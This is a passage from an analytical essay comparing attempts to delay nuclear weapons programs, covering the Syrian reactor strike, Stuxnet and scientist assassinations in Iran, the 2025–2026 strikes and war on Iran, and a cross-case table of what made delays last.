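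Assad fell 17 years after the strike without having acquired a bomb. Not all of that delay should be attributed to the strike, because the civil war would have disrupted almost any Syrian program. The strike's clearest contribution was to keep Syria from producing plutonium before the war began. A reactor that started at the end of 2007 could have made about 16 kg of plutonium, or two significant quantities, by March 2011.

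### The Islamic State argument

In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, took most of Deir ez-Zor province, including the area around Al Kibar. Defenders of the strike have argued that without it, the group might have captured a working reactor. At the Yongbyon reactor's rate, Al Kibar could have made more than 30 kg of plutonium by then, enough for about four bombs.

Calculations of breakout time do not account for the danger that a state may lose control of the nuclear material it makes. The strike removed that danger in Syria, where irradiated fuel in a war zone would have been far more hazardous than the unused rods that inspectors found in 2026.

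Capturing the reactor would not necessarily have given the Islamic State a bomb. It would have needed a reprocessing plant and specialists to run it, and Assad might already have moved the spent fuel and any separated plutonium elsewhere. He would also have had a much stronger reason to defend a reactor than an empty stretch of desert. The war might have gone differently if outside powers had been worried about a Syrian reactor.

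The argument also does not show that bombing was better than diplomacy, since nobody could have captured a reactor that Syria had dismantled under pressure. Although nobody making the decision in 2007 could have foreseen the Islamic State's conquests, they could have known that a government might lose control of a reactor in a remote province. That risk was a sound reason to stop the project by either means.

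## Covert sabotage of Iran's enrichment program

President George W. Bush, who had declined to bomb Syria's reactor, also faced Israeli pressure to attack Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. As Aanonsen recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025), the invasion of Iraq had made another use of force politically untenable, but diplomacy alone might not have satisfied Israel. Bush asked for a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyberattack. The United States and Israel then developed the malware later known as Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010.

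Stuxnet is the best-measured case of secret sabotage against a nuclear program because IAEA inspectors were counting Iran's centrifuges and uranium throughout. Even so, estimates of the delay it caused range from zero to five years.

### What the inspectors recorded

In early November 2009 Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz, in 53 cascades of 164. By the end of January it had disconnected 11 cascades in one section of the plant and was emptying two more elsewhere. Albright, Brannan and Walrond inferred that about 1,000 machines had broken (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010). Surveillance cameras recorded the removals over about six months, according to a Washington Post story summarized by Daily Alert. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges normally failed at rates of up to 10% a year, or about 430 machines in six months. A loss of 1,000 would be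 more than double that.

The cause is less certain than the damage. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a "reasonable explanation" but also looked at faulty parts and poor assembly as possible causes. Those don't explain why centrifuges that Iran had begun installing by early 2008 took so long to fail. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, from January 2011, notes that Iran was short of high-quality parts and that about 2,000 centrifuges had broken since 2007.

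Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, used the IAEA's reports to calculate how much 3.5% enriched uranium Iran was making. The table sets those figures, and one from a follow-up article, beside the number of cascades enriching uranium:

| Date | Cascades enriching | Output in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 30 | 53 kg a month |
| August 2009 | 28 | 57 kg a month |
| November 2009 | 24 | 57 kg a month |
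| January 2010 | 23 | 78 kg a month |
| May 2010 | 24 | 81 kg a month |
| August 2010 | 23 | 80 kg a month |
| November 2010 | 29 | 91 kg a month |
| February 2011 | 31 | about 90 kg a month |

Iran needed about 20 months to get back above the number of cascades it had been running in May 2009, but it replaced broken machines faster than that. By late May 2010, less than four months after inspectors found 11 cascades disconnected, Iran had reconnected six of them.

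Production rose even though nearly a quarter of the cascades had stopped. Jones calculated that output per centrifuge increased by about 75%. Iran may have shut down its worst machines, which would raise the average but not the total, so the remaining centrifuges must have been working better. But they still performed far below the IR-1's design level, and Albright and colleagues found that after February 2010 Iran used more raw material for each kilogram it produced.

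### Between no delay and five years

The largest estimate of the delay came from Kaspersky Lab, a computer security company, which suggested that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* Accounts based on American officials usually put the delay at one to two years. In 2010 US officials estimated that technical problems had left Iran three to five years from a bomb, but that figure is the time remaining, not the delay.

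Jones thought all this was wishful thinking. Running 20% to 23% fewer cascades for 18 months would lose Iran about four months' production at most, and he denied that it had lost even that much, since its production had gone up. Ivanka Barzashka, whose earlier work on enrichment supplied some of the arithmetic for breakout time, called the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) and suggested that Iran may have benefited. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), as quoted by the Cato Institute, allowed for "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment at best.

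The Institute for Science and International Security said in a February 2011 report, quoted by Dawn, that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium.

Barzashka conceded that rising output doesn't rule out a delay, because output might have risen faster without the damage. Jones estimated that one bomb required about 1,900 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%, a stock Iran reached in August 2010. Iran had averaged about 23.5 working cascades since late November 2009. By a rough calculation, it would have reached that stock about two months sooner with 30 cascades running, and nearly five months sooner with all 53 installed cascades running, if each had produced as much as the working cascades actually did.

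Two months is the better estimate, because Iran had not been running all 53 cascades before the breakage and still left 22 idle in February 2011, after most of the repairs. The delay could be longer if Stuxnet also reduced the output of machines that kept working. But Stuxnet cannot have delayed this stock by one to two years, since Iran completed it less than a year after the worst of the damage. A delay that long would have to come from a later expansion that Iran had planned and then postponed. American officials may have had intelligence about such plans, but they have published nothing that would let outsiders check.

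Stuxnet was also only part of a longer campaign. Foreign intelligence services had reportedly tampered with power equipment that Iran bought in Turkey, and governments had spent years disrupting Iran's smuggling networks. Albright and colleagues thought that disrupting Iran's purchases had slowed the centrifuge program significantly. According to the Hertie School, Lindsay later described Stuxnet as part of two decades of covert campaigns. The longer campaign may have delayed the program by much more than two months, but its effect can't be measured from monthly output because there was no undisturbed period for comparison.

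### What the delay was good for

Barzashka's objection to the attack's timing is stronger than her doubts about the damage. She argued, in a passage quoted by Firstpost, that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time for other measures if Iran had been making weapons-grade uranium. In *Cyber Attack, What Cyber Attack?* (2011), Jones estimated that Iran could turn its stock into one bomb's worth of material in a little over two months. A two-month interruption would have roughly doubled that time. But Iran was not making weapons-grade uranium in 2009 or 2010, and the attack revealed a weapon that might have been more useful later.

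Diplomats gained little from the delay. Talks in Geneva in December 2010 and in Istanbul in January 2011 failed, and the deal that finally limited enrichment came in 2015, long after enrichment at Natanz had recovered.

The delay may have mattered more for its effect on what Israel believed. According to a Haaretz report cited by Datamation, President Barack Obama escalated the cyberattacks and worked more closely with Israel to prevent an Israeli air strike. Around the start of 2011, Israeli officials were also saying that an Iranian bomb was still years away. In Bas and Coe's model, a government that thinks a program is far from success waits longer before attacking, even if it is mistaken. Barzashka counted the same mistake as a benefit to Iran, which could expand its program quietly while others thought it was in trouble. She and the operation's defenders could both be right, since the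 belief may have helped postpone a war during years when Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew almost tenfold.

### The killing of scientists

Attackers also targeted the people who ran the program. In November 2010 a bomb killed the nuclear scientist Majid Shahriari in his car. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear engineer, survived a car bombing the same year. He later led Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, and in 2013 he confirmed that Natanz would get more than 3,000 new centrifuges of a better design. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear program. Many people blame Israel for his death.

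In *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* (2025), the political scientists Jordan and Whitlark count ten Iranian nuclear scientists killed in attacks from 2007 until Israel's campaign of June 2025. They have also compiled a dataset of nearly 100 cases of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025. It includes any case in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist while trying to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction, so the total is much larger than the number of deaths. At least four countries (the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union) targeted scientists working on nine national nuclear programs. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

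Some attacks were meant to frighten suppliers. In 1980 Israel's Mossad allegedly bombed the home of Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli and the offices of his firm as a warning to Europeans helping Iraq.

Jordan and Whitlark conclude that targeting scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make a state want nuclear weapons more. Their article doesn't estimate how many months a killing delays a program. Such an estimate would be hard to make for Iran because inspectors can count centrifuges but can't measure expertise, and because the killings overlapped with sanctions, cyberattacks and the 2015 deal. Thousands of other scientists may work in the program. Iran began enriching to 60% within five months of Fakhrizadeh's death, so enrichment didn't depend on him. If his death set back weapon design, outsiders would have been much less likely to notice.

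### What secrecy changes

In January 2010 the inspectors did not know why so many centrifuges were failing, and apparently neither did the Iranian technicians, according to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day*. Aanonsen reports that managers at Natanz blamed human error. This kind of mistake can prolong a delay, because engineers who suspect their own staff or parts may switch off sound machines and look for faults that don't exist instead of dealing with the sabotage. In November 2009, before the mass removals, 12 of the 18 cascades in the worst-affected section were standing by without uranium. Iran may have been keeping them out of use until it understood the problem.

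The need for secrecy also limits how much damage an attacker can do. The IR-1 broke down so often that people at Natanz could mistake sabotage for ordinary breakdowns, but they could hardly have done so if every machine in the plant had failed in a week. Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist whose work Aanonsen reviews, argues that cyber operations involve trade-offs between speed, intensity and control, and he later added secrecy. A single secret operation is therefore unlikely to cause a long delay.

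A secret attack gives the target's leaders less cause for public defiance. They may not know about it, and if they find out, they can limit the humiliation by playing it down. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with only "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, who then ran the Atomic Energy Organization, claimed that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. The IAEA's figures make that very hard to believe. But by playing down the damage, Iran's leaders could avoid promising revenge, as Assad did after Al Kibar.

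The attackers concealed their identities, but killings by car bomb could not be passed off as accidents. By 2014 a museum in Tehran was displaying the wrecked cars in which four of the scientists had died. Jordan and Whitlark warn that turning victims into martyrs can strengthen support for a government, which may then redouble its nuclear work.

Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. Sabotage can slow a program while other pressure pushes a state to negotiate, but it gives negotiators almost nothing to trade. A government that imposes sanctions can offer to lift them, and the target can see whether it has. The United States could not easily offer to stop sabotage it did not acknowledge, and Iran would have had trouble checking such a promise, because any new breakdowns could have been caused by either another attack or bad workmanship.

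### What discovery changes

Stuxnet became publicly known in 2010, after spreading well beyond Natanz. That November Iran briefly halted enrichment there, and Albright and colleagues wondered whether Iran was clearing Stuxnet from its computers. Barzashka argued that the attack had made Iran more careful about protecting its nuclear sites, which would make later cyberattacks harder. This is the best argument that Stuxnet was a net loss for the attackers, but its strength depends on how well Iran's defenses worked, which outsiders can't measure.

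Datamation quotes a weaker argument from the New York Post, that Iran moved from 3.5% to 20% enrichment after the attack. Iran took that step in February 2010, when its technicians probably still didn't know why their centrifuges were breaking, so the sabotage can hardly have provoked it.

Sabotage that is discovered can also provoke retaliation in kind. In December 2010 Albright and colleagues warned that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified version of Stuxnet, and that such an attack could shut down large parts of a power grid. According to scholars whom Aanonsen cites, Iran then made its own cyber capabilities a priority, and it deployed data-wiping software within two years of understanding what had happened at Natanz. Iran might have developed these weapons anyway. But such attacks may harm people who had no part in the original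 sabotage, and a calculation of net delay doesn't include that harm.

Sabotage continued despite better protection. In April 2021 a sudden blackout hit Natanz, and Zetter reported in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that Albright suspected it had destroyed centrifuges. This time the news was public almost immediately, and Iran began enriching to 60% the same month. Iran had already been exceeding the 2015 deal's limits for nearly two years, so the blackout probably did not determine its overall direction. But it gave Iran's leaders a public reason to enrich to 60%, which shortened the breakout time by far more than the loss of a few hundred centrifuges could lengthen it.

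## The strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and the war of 2026

Sabotage had slowed Iran's enrichment program without stopping it, and by June 2025 Iran could probably have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a week. On June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The bombing wrecked the plants that had made such a quick breakout possible and ended the inspections that had let outsiders calculate breakout time.

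### The twelve-day war

Israel bombed Natanz on the first day and killed several of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. One of them, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, had survived the car bomb of 2010. By the end of the war Israel had killed more than a dozen scientists. It also hit buildings at Isfahan, including a conversion plant that made uranium gas for the centrifuges.

Israel had no bomb heavy enough to reach Fordow, so it needed American help there. B-2 bombers dropped the largest conventional bombs in the US arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and Tomahawk missiles hit Isfahan, according to Lebanon24's summary of New York Times reporting.

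The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be running. They did not touch a complex in central Iran that US agencies call Pickaxe Mountain, whose halls are deeper than American conventional bombs can reach. The enriched uranium probably survived. The IAEA believes that about half of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. That half is enough for about five bombs.

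### Why the damage estimates disagree

President Trump announced on the night of the American strikes that they had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment, which leaked three days later, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at only a few months, though the agency had low confidence in it. CIA Director John Ratcliffe then said that Iran would need years to rebuild several destroyed facilities. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission claimed a delay of many years, provided Iran could not get at its nuclear material. In early July Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, put the delay at one to two years.

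Outside government, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the attacks had effectively destroyed the centrifuge program, but warned that Iran still had enriched uranium and centrifuges it had never installed. The two CSIS ranges described earlier depended on whether Iran could reach its uranium stock.

Before the June 2025 war, US agencies thought Iran could enrich the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times ran almost a year later as *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*.

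| Date | Source | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 21, 2025 | President Trump | "Obliterated" | Damage to the enrichment sites |
| June 24, 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | A few months | Delay to the program |
| June 24, 2025 | Institute for Science and International Security | "Effectively destroyed" | Centrifuge program, leaving out stored uranium and machines |
| June 25, 2025 | CIA director | Years | Time to rebuild key facilities |
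| June 25, 2025 | Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Delay to a weapon, if Iran cannot reach its material |
| Soon after the strikes | CSIS | 1 to 3 months, or at least 6 to 12 | Breakout time, with and without the stock |
| July 2, 2025 | Pentagon | 1 to 2 years | Delay to the program |
| Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence, as reported by Reuters | 9 to 12 months | Time to build one bomb |

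Some of these statements are compatible. Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz and still be able to make a single bomb in less than one year, because a small plant is enough to finish enriching a bomb's worth of 60% uranium. Trump and Ratcliffe were talking mainly about buildings, which satellites can photograph. A government worried about a first bomb needs to know what Iran could do without those buildings.

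The Pentagon's figure is harder to reconcile with the later intelligence. If the strikes had added one to two years to the time Iran needed to build a first bomb, that time would have risen from 3–6 months to 15–30 months. US agencies put it at 9–12 months, an increase of about six months. The Pentagon's estimate could still be right for rebuilding the whole program, but the leaked assessment that the White House dismissed was closer on the time needed for one bomb.

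The nine to twelve months are counted from when Iran starts to build a bomb, so the estimate could still be the same in May 2026, nearly eleven months after the strikes. People sometimes misread "set back by a year" as meaning a bomb in the summer of 2026. Breakout time is also counted from when Iran starts, but it doesn't include weaponization. Before the strikes, weaponization accounted for almost all of the estimated three to six months, since the enrichment would have taken about a week.

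The six-month estimate could be too low. Albright told Reuters that the killings of scientists had added significant uncertainty to Iran's ability to build a bomb that works as intended. He agreed that bombs cannot destroy knowledge, but said "know-how certainly can be destroyed". That is plausible for weapon design, where a few people may have experience that written records don't replace. But nobody has published an estimate of how many months of delay the loss of that experience would add.

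### What the inspectors no longer know

Shortly before the June 2025 strikes, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned their first visit for June 13, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the highly enriched uranium was still nearby.

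Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before the war, but Iran then suspended all cooperation. In early September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo that some inspections would resume. Inspectors went to the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran research reactor and three other undamaged sites in the capital, according to *Unable to verify uranium*, an Associated Press report published by Castanet. Iran did not let them into the bombed plants.

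The Cairo agreement lasted only weeks. Britain, France and Germany had already begun "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 settlement that allowed a party to restore the UN sanctions the settlement had lifted. They wanted Iran to negotiate directly with the United States, cooperate fully with the IAEA and account for its uranium. When the sanctions returned in late September, freezing Iranian assets abroad and banning arms deals, Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement. The European governments had used their strongest legal threat to get inspectors back in, but carrying it out had the opposite effect. The loss may have been small, since the agreement had not given inspectors access to the enriched uranium.

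In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium at the bombed sites. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record, kept through visits, cameras and seals, of how much material a state has and where it is. If inspectors return after a gap, they can weigh what Iran shows them, but they may need a long time to find out whether anything missing is buried under rubble or hidden somewhere else. The agency's rules call for monthly checks on such material, according to The Insider, so by November 2026 it had missed about 17 in a row.

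### The war that began in February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Vice President JD Vance said at the start that the aim was to prevent Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 other senior figures, according to Bulin's summary for the Ukrainian site Babel (*Reuters*). On March 8 the clerics of the Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

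Most of the bombing had little to do with that aim. American aircraft mainly hit conventional forces, arms factories and the leadership, while Israel hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. After two months of war, US agencies had not changed their estimate of nine to twelve months. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst who led assessments of Iran's program, told Reuters this was unsurprising because Iran still had all its nuclear material, as far as anyone knew. He thought the material was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending ground troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take it, which suggests they saw no way to deal with it from the air.

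A truce in early April ended the heaviest fighting. Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, later signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Both sides had violated the memorandum by July, according to Ynetnews' *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says*. That month US analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The United States and Iran were still exchanging fire in the Gulf in mid-November.

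In June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded access to the sites and the uranium but did not involve the Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). In September it referred Iran to the council for the first time in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The referral had no visible effect on access. On November 13 Grossi reported that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Inspectors could not find or verify the 60% uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times.

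Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It did let inspectors into Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and is of little use for a bomb. At a board meeting on November 18 and 19, Russia and China backed Iran's demand for guarantees against attack before full inspections resumed. The United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted that Iran had no right to suspend inspections, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

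Iran has a real security reason for keeping inspectors out. An accurate account of the surviving uranium would show an attacker where to strike, and both wars followed critical IAEA findings. The US government has offered up to $20 million for information about the program, and Iran cited this offer when it asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential. But a state preparing to build a bomb would also refuse inspections and could give the same reasons, so outsiders can infer very little about Iran's intentions from its refusal.

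### Breakout time without its inputs

Outsiders no longer know how much enriched uranium Iran can reach or how many centrifuges it can run. The table shows how much this matters. It uses the enrichment formula with 0.4% tails, cascades of 170 centrifuges, and an output of 6 SWU a year per centrifuge, the figure *Coming Up Short* used for Iran's machines in 2025.

| Working centrifuges | From 60% uranium | From 3.67% uranium | From natural uranium |
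|---|---|---|---|
| One cascade | about 6 weeks | about 21 months | about 4.6 years |
| Six cascades | about 1 week | about 3.5 months | about 9 months |

The times are for an ideal plant that is already running and has enough feed. If Iran has no working cascade, it must first install one, which may take months and adds the same amount to every figure in the top row. Anyone can therefore get a short or long breakout time by choosing the assumptions, and inspectors have verified nothing since June 2025 that would show which assumptions are wrong.

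The first column also shows why the uranium matters more than the wrecked plants. In late 2024 Iran had about 2,500 IR-6 centrifuges installed. One cascade, about 7% of that number, could turn the whole stock of 60% enriched uranium into material for ten bombs in about 14 months if it ran without trouble. Bombing has to destroy almost every centrifuge, including those in storage, to stop a state that still has such a stock. Without the 60% uranium, the same cascade would be nearly useless for a quick dash to a bomb.

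The US estimate of nine to twelve months must rest on assumptions about these inputs, perhaps supported by secret intelligence. Reuters found a broad consensus among the agencies but also some outlying assessments. No comparable Israeli figure is public, apart from the claim of "many years" in June 2025, which depended on Iran not getting access to its nuclear material.

Under the 2015 deal, inspectors could expect to notice a breakout attempt at a declared site within about two weeks. Now outsiders depend on satellites, intercepted messages and informants. These can work well. Israel tracked Iran moving some centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, according to Israel National News' *US intelligence*. But a plant that uses one or a few cascades is small, and the IAEA cannot locate even a plant that Iran declared.

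### Whether Iran now wants a bomb

For decades Iranian officials cited a religious ruling by Ali Khamenei against nuclear weapons. Analysts of the region thought he was keeping Iran's intentions ambiguous to deter an attack without building a bomb. The two wars discredited that policy among many Iranian politicians. In Vanguardia's *Irán debate su doctrina nuclear tras dos guerras con EU e Israel*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report, the Iran analyst Mohammad Ali Shabani says Iranians were punished for a bomb they didn't have. Trump may have strengthened the argument for building one when he told a Republican convention in September that if Iran had a nuclear weapon, he would be phoning its leader to ask what he could do for him, instead of bombing the country.

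Demands that had come mainly from hard-liners have spread to Friday sermons and state institutions. In September a member of parliament introduced a bill to leave the NPT and asked for it to be treated as extremely urgent, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). On November 12 the Assembly of Experts called a review of treaty membership and defense policy an "unavoidable necessity", according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) considers the statement significant because it came from the body that had elected the new supreme leader, not from a group of radical deputies.

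Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, confirmed in the autumn that leaders were discussing nuclear policy but said they had made no new decision. UA.News' *More Iranian officials back revising nuclear doctrine* reports that President Pezeshkian and Hassan Rouhani, a former president, still support a peaceful program. Kourosh Ahmadi, a former diplomat, warned that trying to build a bomb could increase the risk of another attack, the same danger that Debs and Monteiro describe in their model.

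Some of the talk may also be meant to influence Washington. Calls for a bomb grew louder while Qatar was mediating between the United States and Iran, and analysts suggested that they were a form of pressure, according to the Ukrainian site Slovo i Dilo. Supporters describe the bomb as a "national demand", but Libnanews' *Irán* notes that no representative poll supports this claim.

The new leader's views are the most important evidence and the hardest to get. US intelligence agencies believe that Mojtaba Khamenei is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was. They think he sees little use in a crude device and wants a warhead small enough for a long-range missile. Most of the evidence comes from before the war. He was seriously wounded on the day his father died and has not appeared in public since. The assessment also reached the press in July, while Trump was deciding whether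 to expand the air campaign. If the assessment is correct, Khamenei wants a weapon that would probably take longer to build than the single bomb in the American estimate.

Isfahani (2026), in *Iran’s ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, goes further and describes Iran as racing toward a bomb and the missiles to carry it. He points to an order in Mojtaba's name to respond to threats "with no geographical limit", and to the end of a self-imposed limit on missile range. These are good evidence that Iran has become less cautious about missiles, but they don't show that anyone is enriching uranium or designing a warhead.

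### Whether Iran still can build one

Grossi, however, said in October 2026 that there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. US officials said in July that Iran had not resumed enrichment, and Trump acknowledged that there was no sign of it at Pickaxe Mountain. The officials thought Iran had moved centrifuges there mainly to protect them. That is consistent with a program in hiding, though the same centrifuges would be the obvious starting point for a new plant.

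Iran's missile program suggests that its inactivity at the nuclear sites is partly a choice. Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, said that Iran had completely rebuilt its missile arsenal in the eight months between the two wars, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. The White House claimed in April 2026 that the second war had "razed" the arsenal, but US intelligence later put it at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Assembling missiles from stored parts is easier than building an enrichment plant, but a country that could do this under bombardment could probably have cleared some rubble at Natanz. Iran may have held back because any visible repair would invite another strike. If so, the delay could end soon after the threat of strikes does.

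### The strikes as a way of gaining time

Before June 2025, Iran's breakout time was so short that other governments would have had almost no time to respond. Defenders of the strikes can fairly say that this danger is much smaller now. Iran would first have to set up centrifuges, knowing that foreign intelligence services are watching and two air forces are ready to attack. More than 17 months after the first strikes, nobody has publicly identified a working enrichment plant in Iran. If a government is close to deciding to build a bomb, even a six-month delay could matter a great deal.

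US intelligence had assessed that Iran was not building a weapon. If that was right, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need for a bomb it had not started building. They also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium, strengthened the argument inside Iran for having a bomb, and led to a much larger war eight months later. The strikes made a settlement harder to reach as well. When Iran refused to attend talks in April 2026, its foreign ministry said it could not forget that the United States had attacked during earlier talks.

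An illustrative calculation shows how easily a change in motive can outweigh a six-month delay. Suppose Iran had a 5% chance each year of deciding to build a bomb, and would then need four and a half months, the middle of the prewar estimate. If nobody stopped it, its chance of having a bomb within five years would be 21%. If the work took ten and a half months instead, the chance would fall to 19%. But if the strikes also raised the yearly chance of a decision to 5.6%, they would cancel that benefit, and if they raised it to 10%, the chance of a bomb within five years would be 35%.

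The condition "if nobody stopped it" favors the critics, because a longer project is easier to catch. If the yearly chance doubled, outsiders would have to stop about four in ten attempts that they would previously have missed to bring the risk back to its earlier level. The main disagreement is over whether they can do this without inspectors. The tracking of centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain is encouraging, but the Isfahan plant and 440.9 kg of uranium are missing. Iran could also respond to surveillance by first doing work that is hard to see, such as weapon design, and leaving enrichment until last.

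On the public evidence, the strikes gained a modest and uncertain amount of time, and preserving that delay probably requires a continuing readiness to attack. Supporters cannot yet claim that the strikes ended Iran's program, because Iran still has its most highly enriched uranium and may have enough centrifuges to enrich it further. No Iranian leader is known to have ordered a bomb, so it is also too early for critics to say that the strikes caused Iran to pursue one. But seventeen months of apparent inactivity is too short a period to rule out secret work. Two years after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the CIA still saw no weapons program in Iraq, although one had already begun in secret.

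## What separated the delays that lasted from those that did not

The cases so far cover nine attempts to slow nuclear programs in seven countries. The table starts with the four countries where, as far as outsiders know, the program ended for good. Several of the delays are rough estimates.

| Case and means | Estimated delay | Could outsiders see the program? | Was another route open? | State's motive | Use of the time | Outcome |
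|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76: denied supplies, pressure from allies | Not measured; the program ended about 5 years later | Mostly | Only a homemade plant, slow and easy to detect | Lasted until Park's death | The United States repaired the alliance | Gave up around 1981 |
| Taiwan, 1973–88: repeated American pressure | About 10 years between the two main rounds | Yes, through inspectors and a CIA source | A secret plant, which the CIA found | Persisted | The CIA kept its source in place | Closed in 1988 |
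| Libya, to 2003: its own failures, sanctions, a seized shipment | About 30 years, mostly self-inflicted | Partly | Buying from the Khan network | Faded | Secret talks | Gave up in 2003 |
| Syria, 2007: air strike | 2.5 to 4.5 years | Barely | None known | Unknown | No plan; civil war followed | No known second attempt |
| North Korea, 1994–2002: negotiated freeze | 8 years for plutonium, none for uranium | Plutonium sites only | Yes, enrichment | Persisted | Little until 1999 | First test in 2006 |
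| Iraq, 1981: air strike | Between a few years gained and several lost | Declared sites only | Yes, enrichment | Became an organized project | Almost nothing | Near a bomb by 1991, then stopped by war and inspections |
| Iran, 2009–10: sabotage | About 2 months for Stuxnet | Yes | Not needed; Iran made repairs | No clear change | Failed talks; perhaps a postponed Israeli strike | Enrichment recovered and grew |
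| Iran, 2015–19: negotiated limits | Breakout time of 7 to 12 months, up from 2 to 3, for 3.5 years | Yes | Secret plants, which the deal made harder | No known decision to build a bomb | No further agreement | Breakout time of about a week by 2022 |
| Iran, 2025: air strikes | About 6 months to a first bomb | No | A small secret plant using surviving uranium | Calls for a bomb grew | Talks, then a second war | Undecided |

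The method of delay doesn't explain which delays lasted. Air strikes and bargaining each succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Denying supplies helped end South Korea's program but not Pakistan's.

### When governments attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to do either when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests conflicted. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

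In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code. They got the same coefficient for violent conflict, 2.845, which is nearly three times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test whether the result would hold with different cases or controls.

The finding about costs is hard to reconcile with some of the histories in Fuhrmann's later survey. In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared that other countries would condemn them. The United States did not bomb China or North Korea, partly because of the military costs. One possible explanation is that the dataset includes plans as well as attacks, so India's canceled strike still counts as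 a case of serious interest. Costs may strongly deter governments from carrying out an attack while doing little to keep them from planning one.

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran had no history of direct war with Israel or the United States. Israel attacked in 2025, but by then the two countries had started fighting directly. According to Jordan and Whitlark, Israel had already destroyed Iranian air defenses around Tehran and near important nuclear sites. The forecast was wrong, but the attack is consistent with the theory behind it.

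*Unfair Fights*, another statistical study of conflict over nuclear programs, finds that conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a state that is conventionally weak but rising. In the numerical examples of Bas and Coe's model, a much stronger attacker strikes whether the program is fast or slow. If both are right, slowing a program does least to prevent war between the states most likely to fight.

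### Whether attacks delay a bomb

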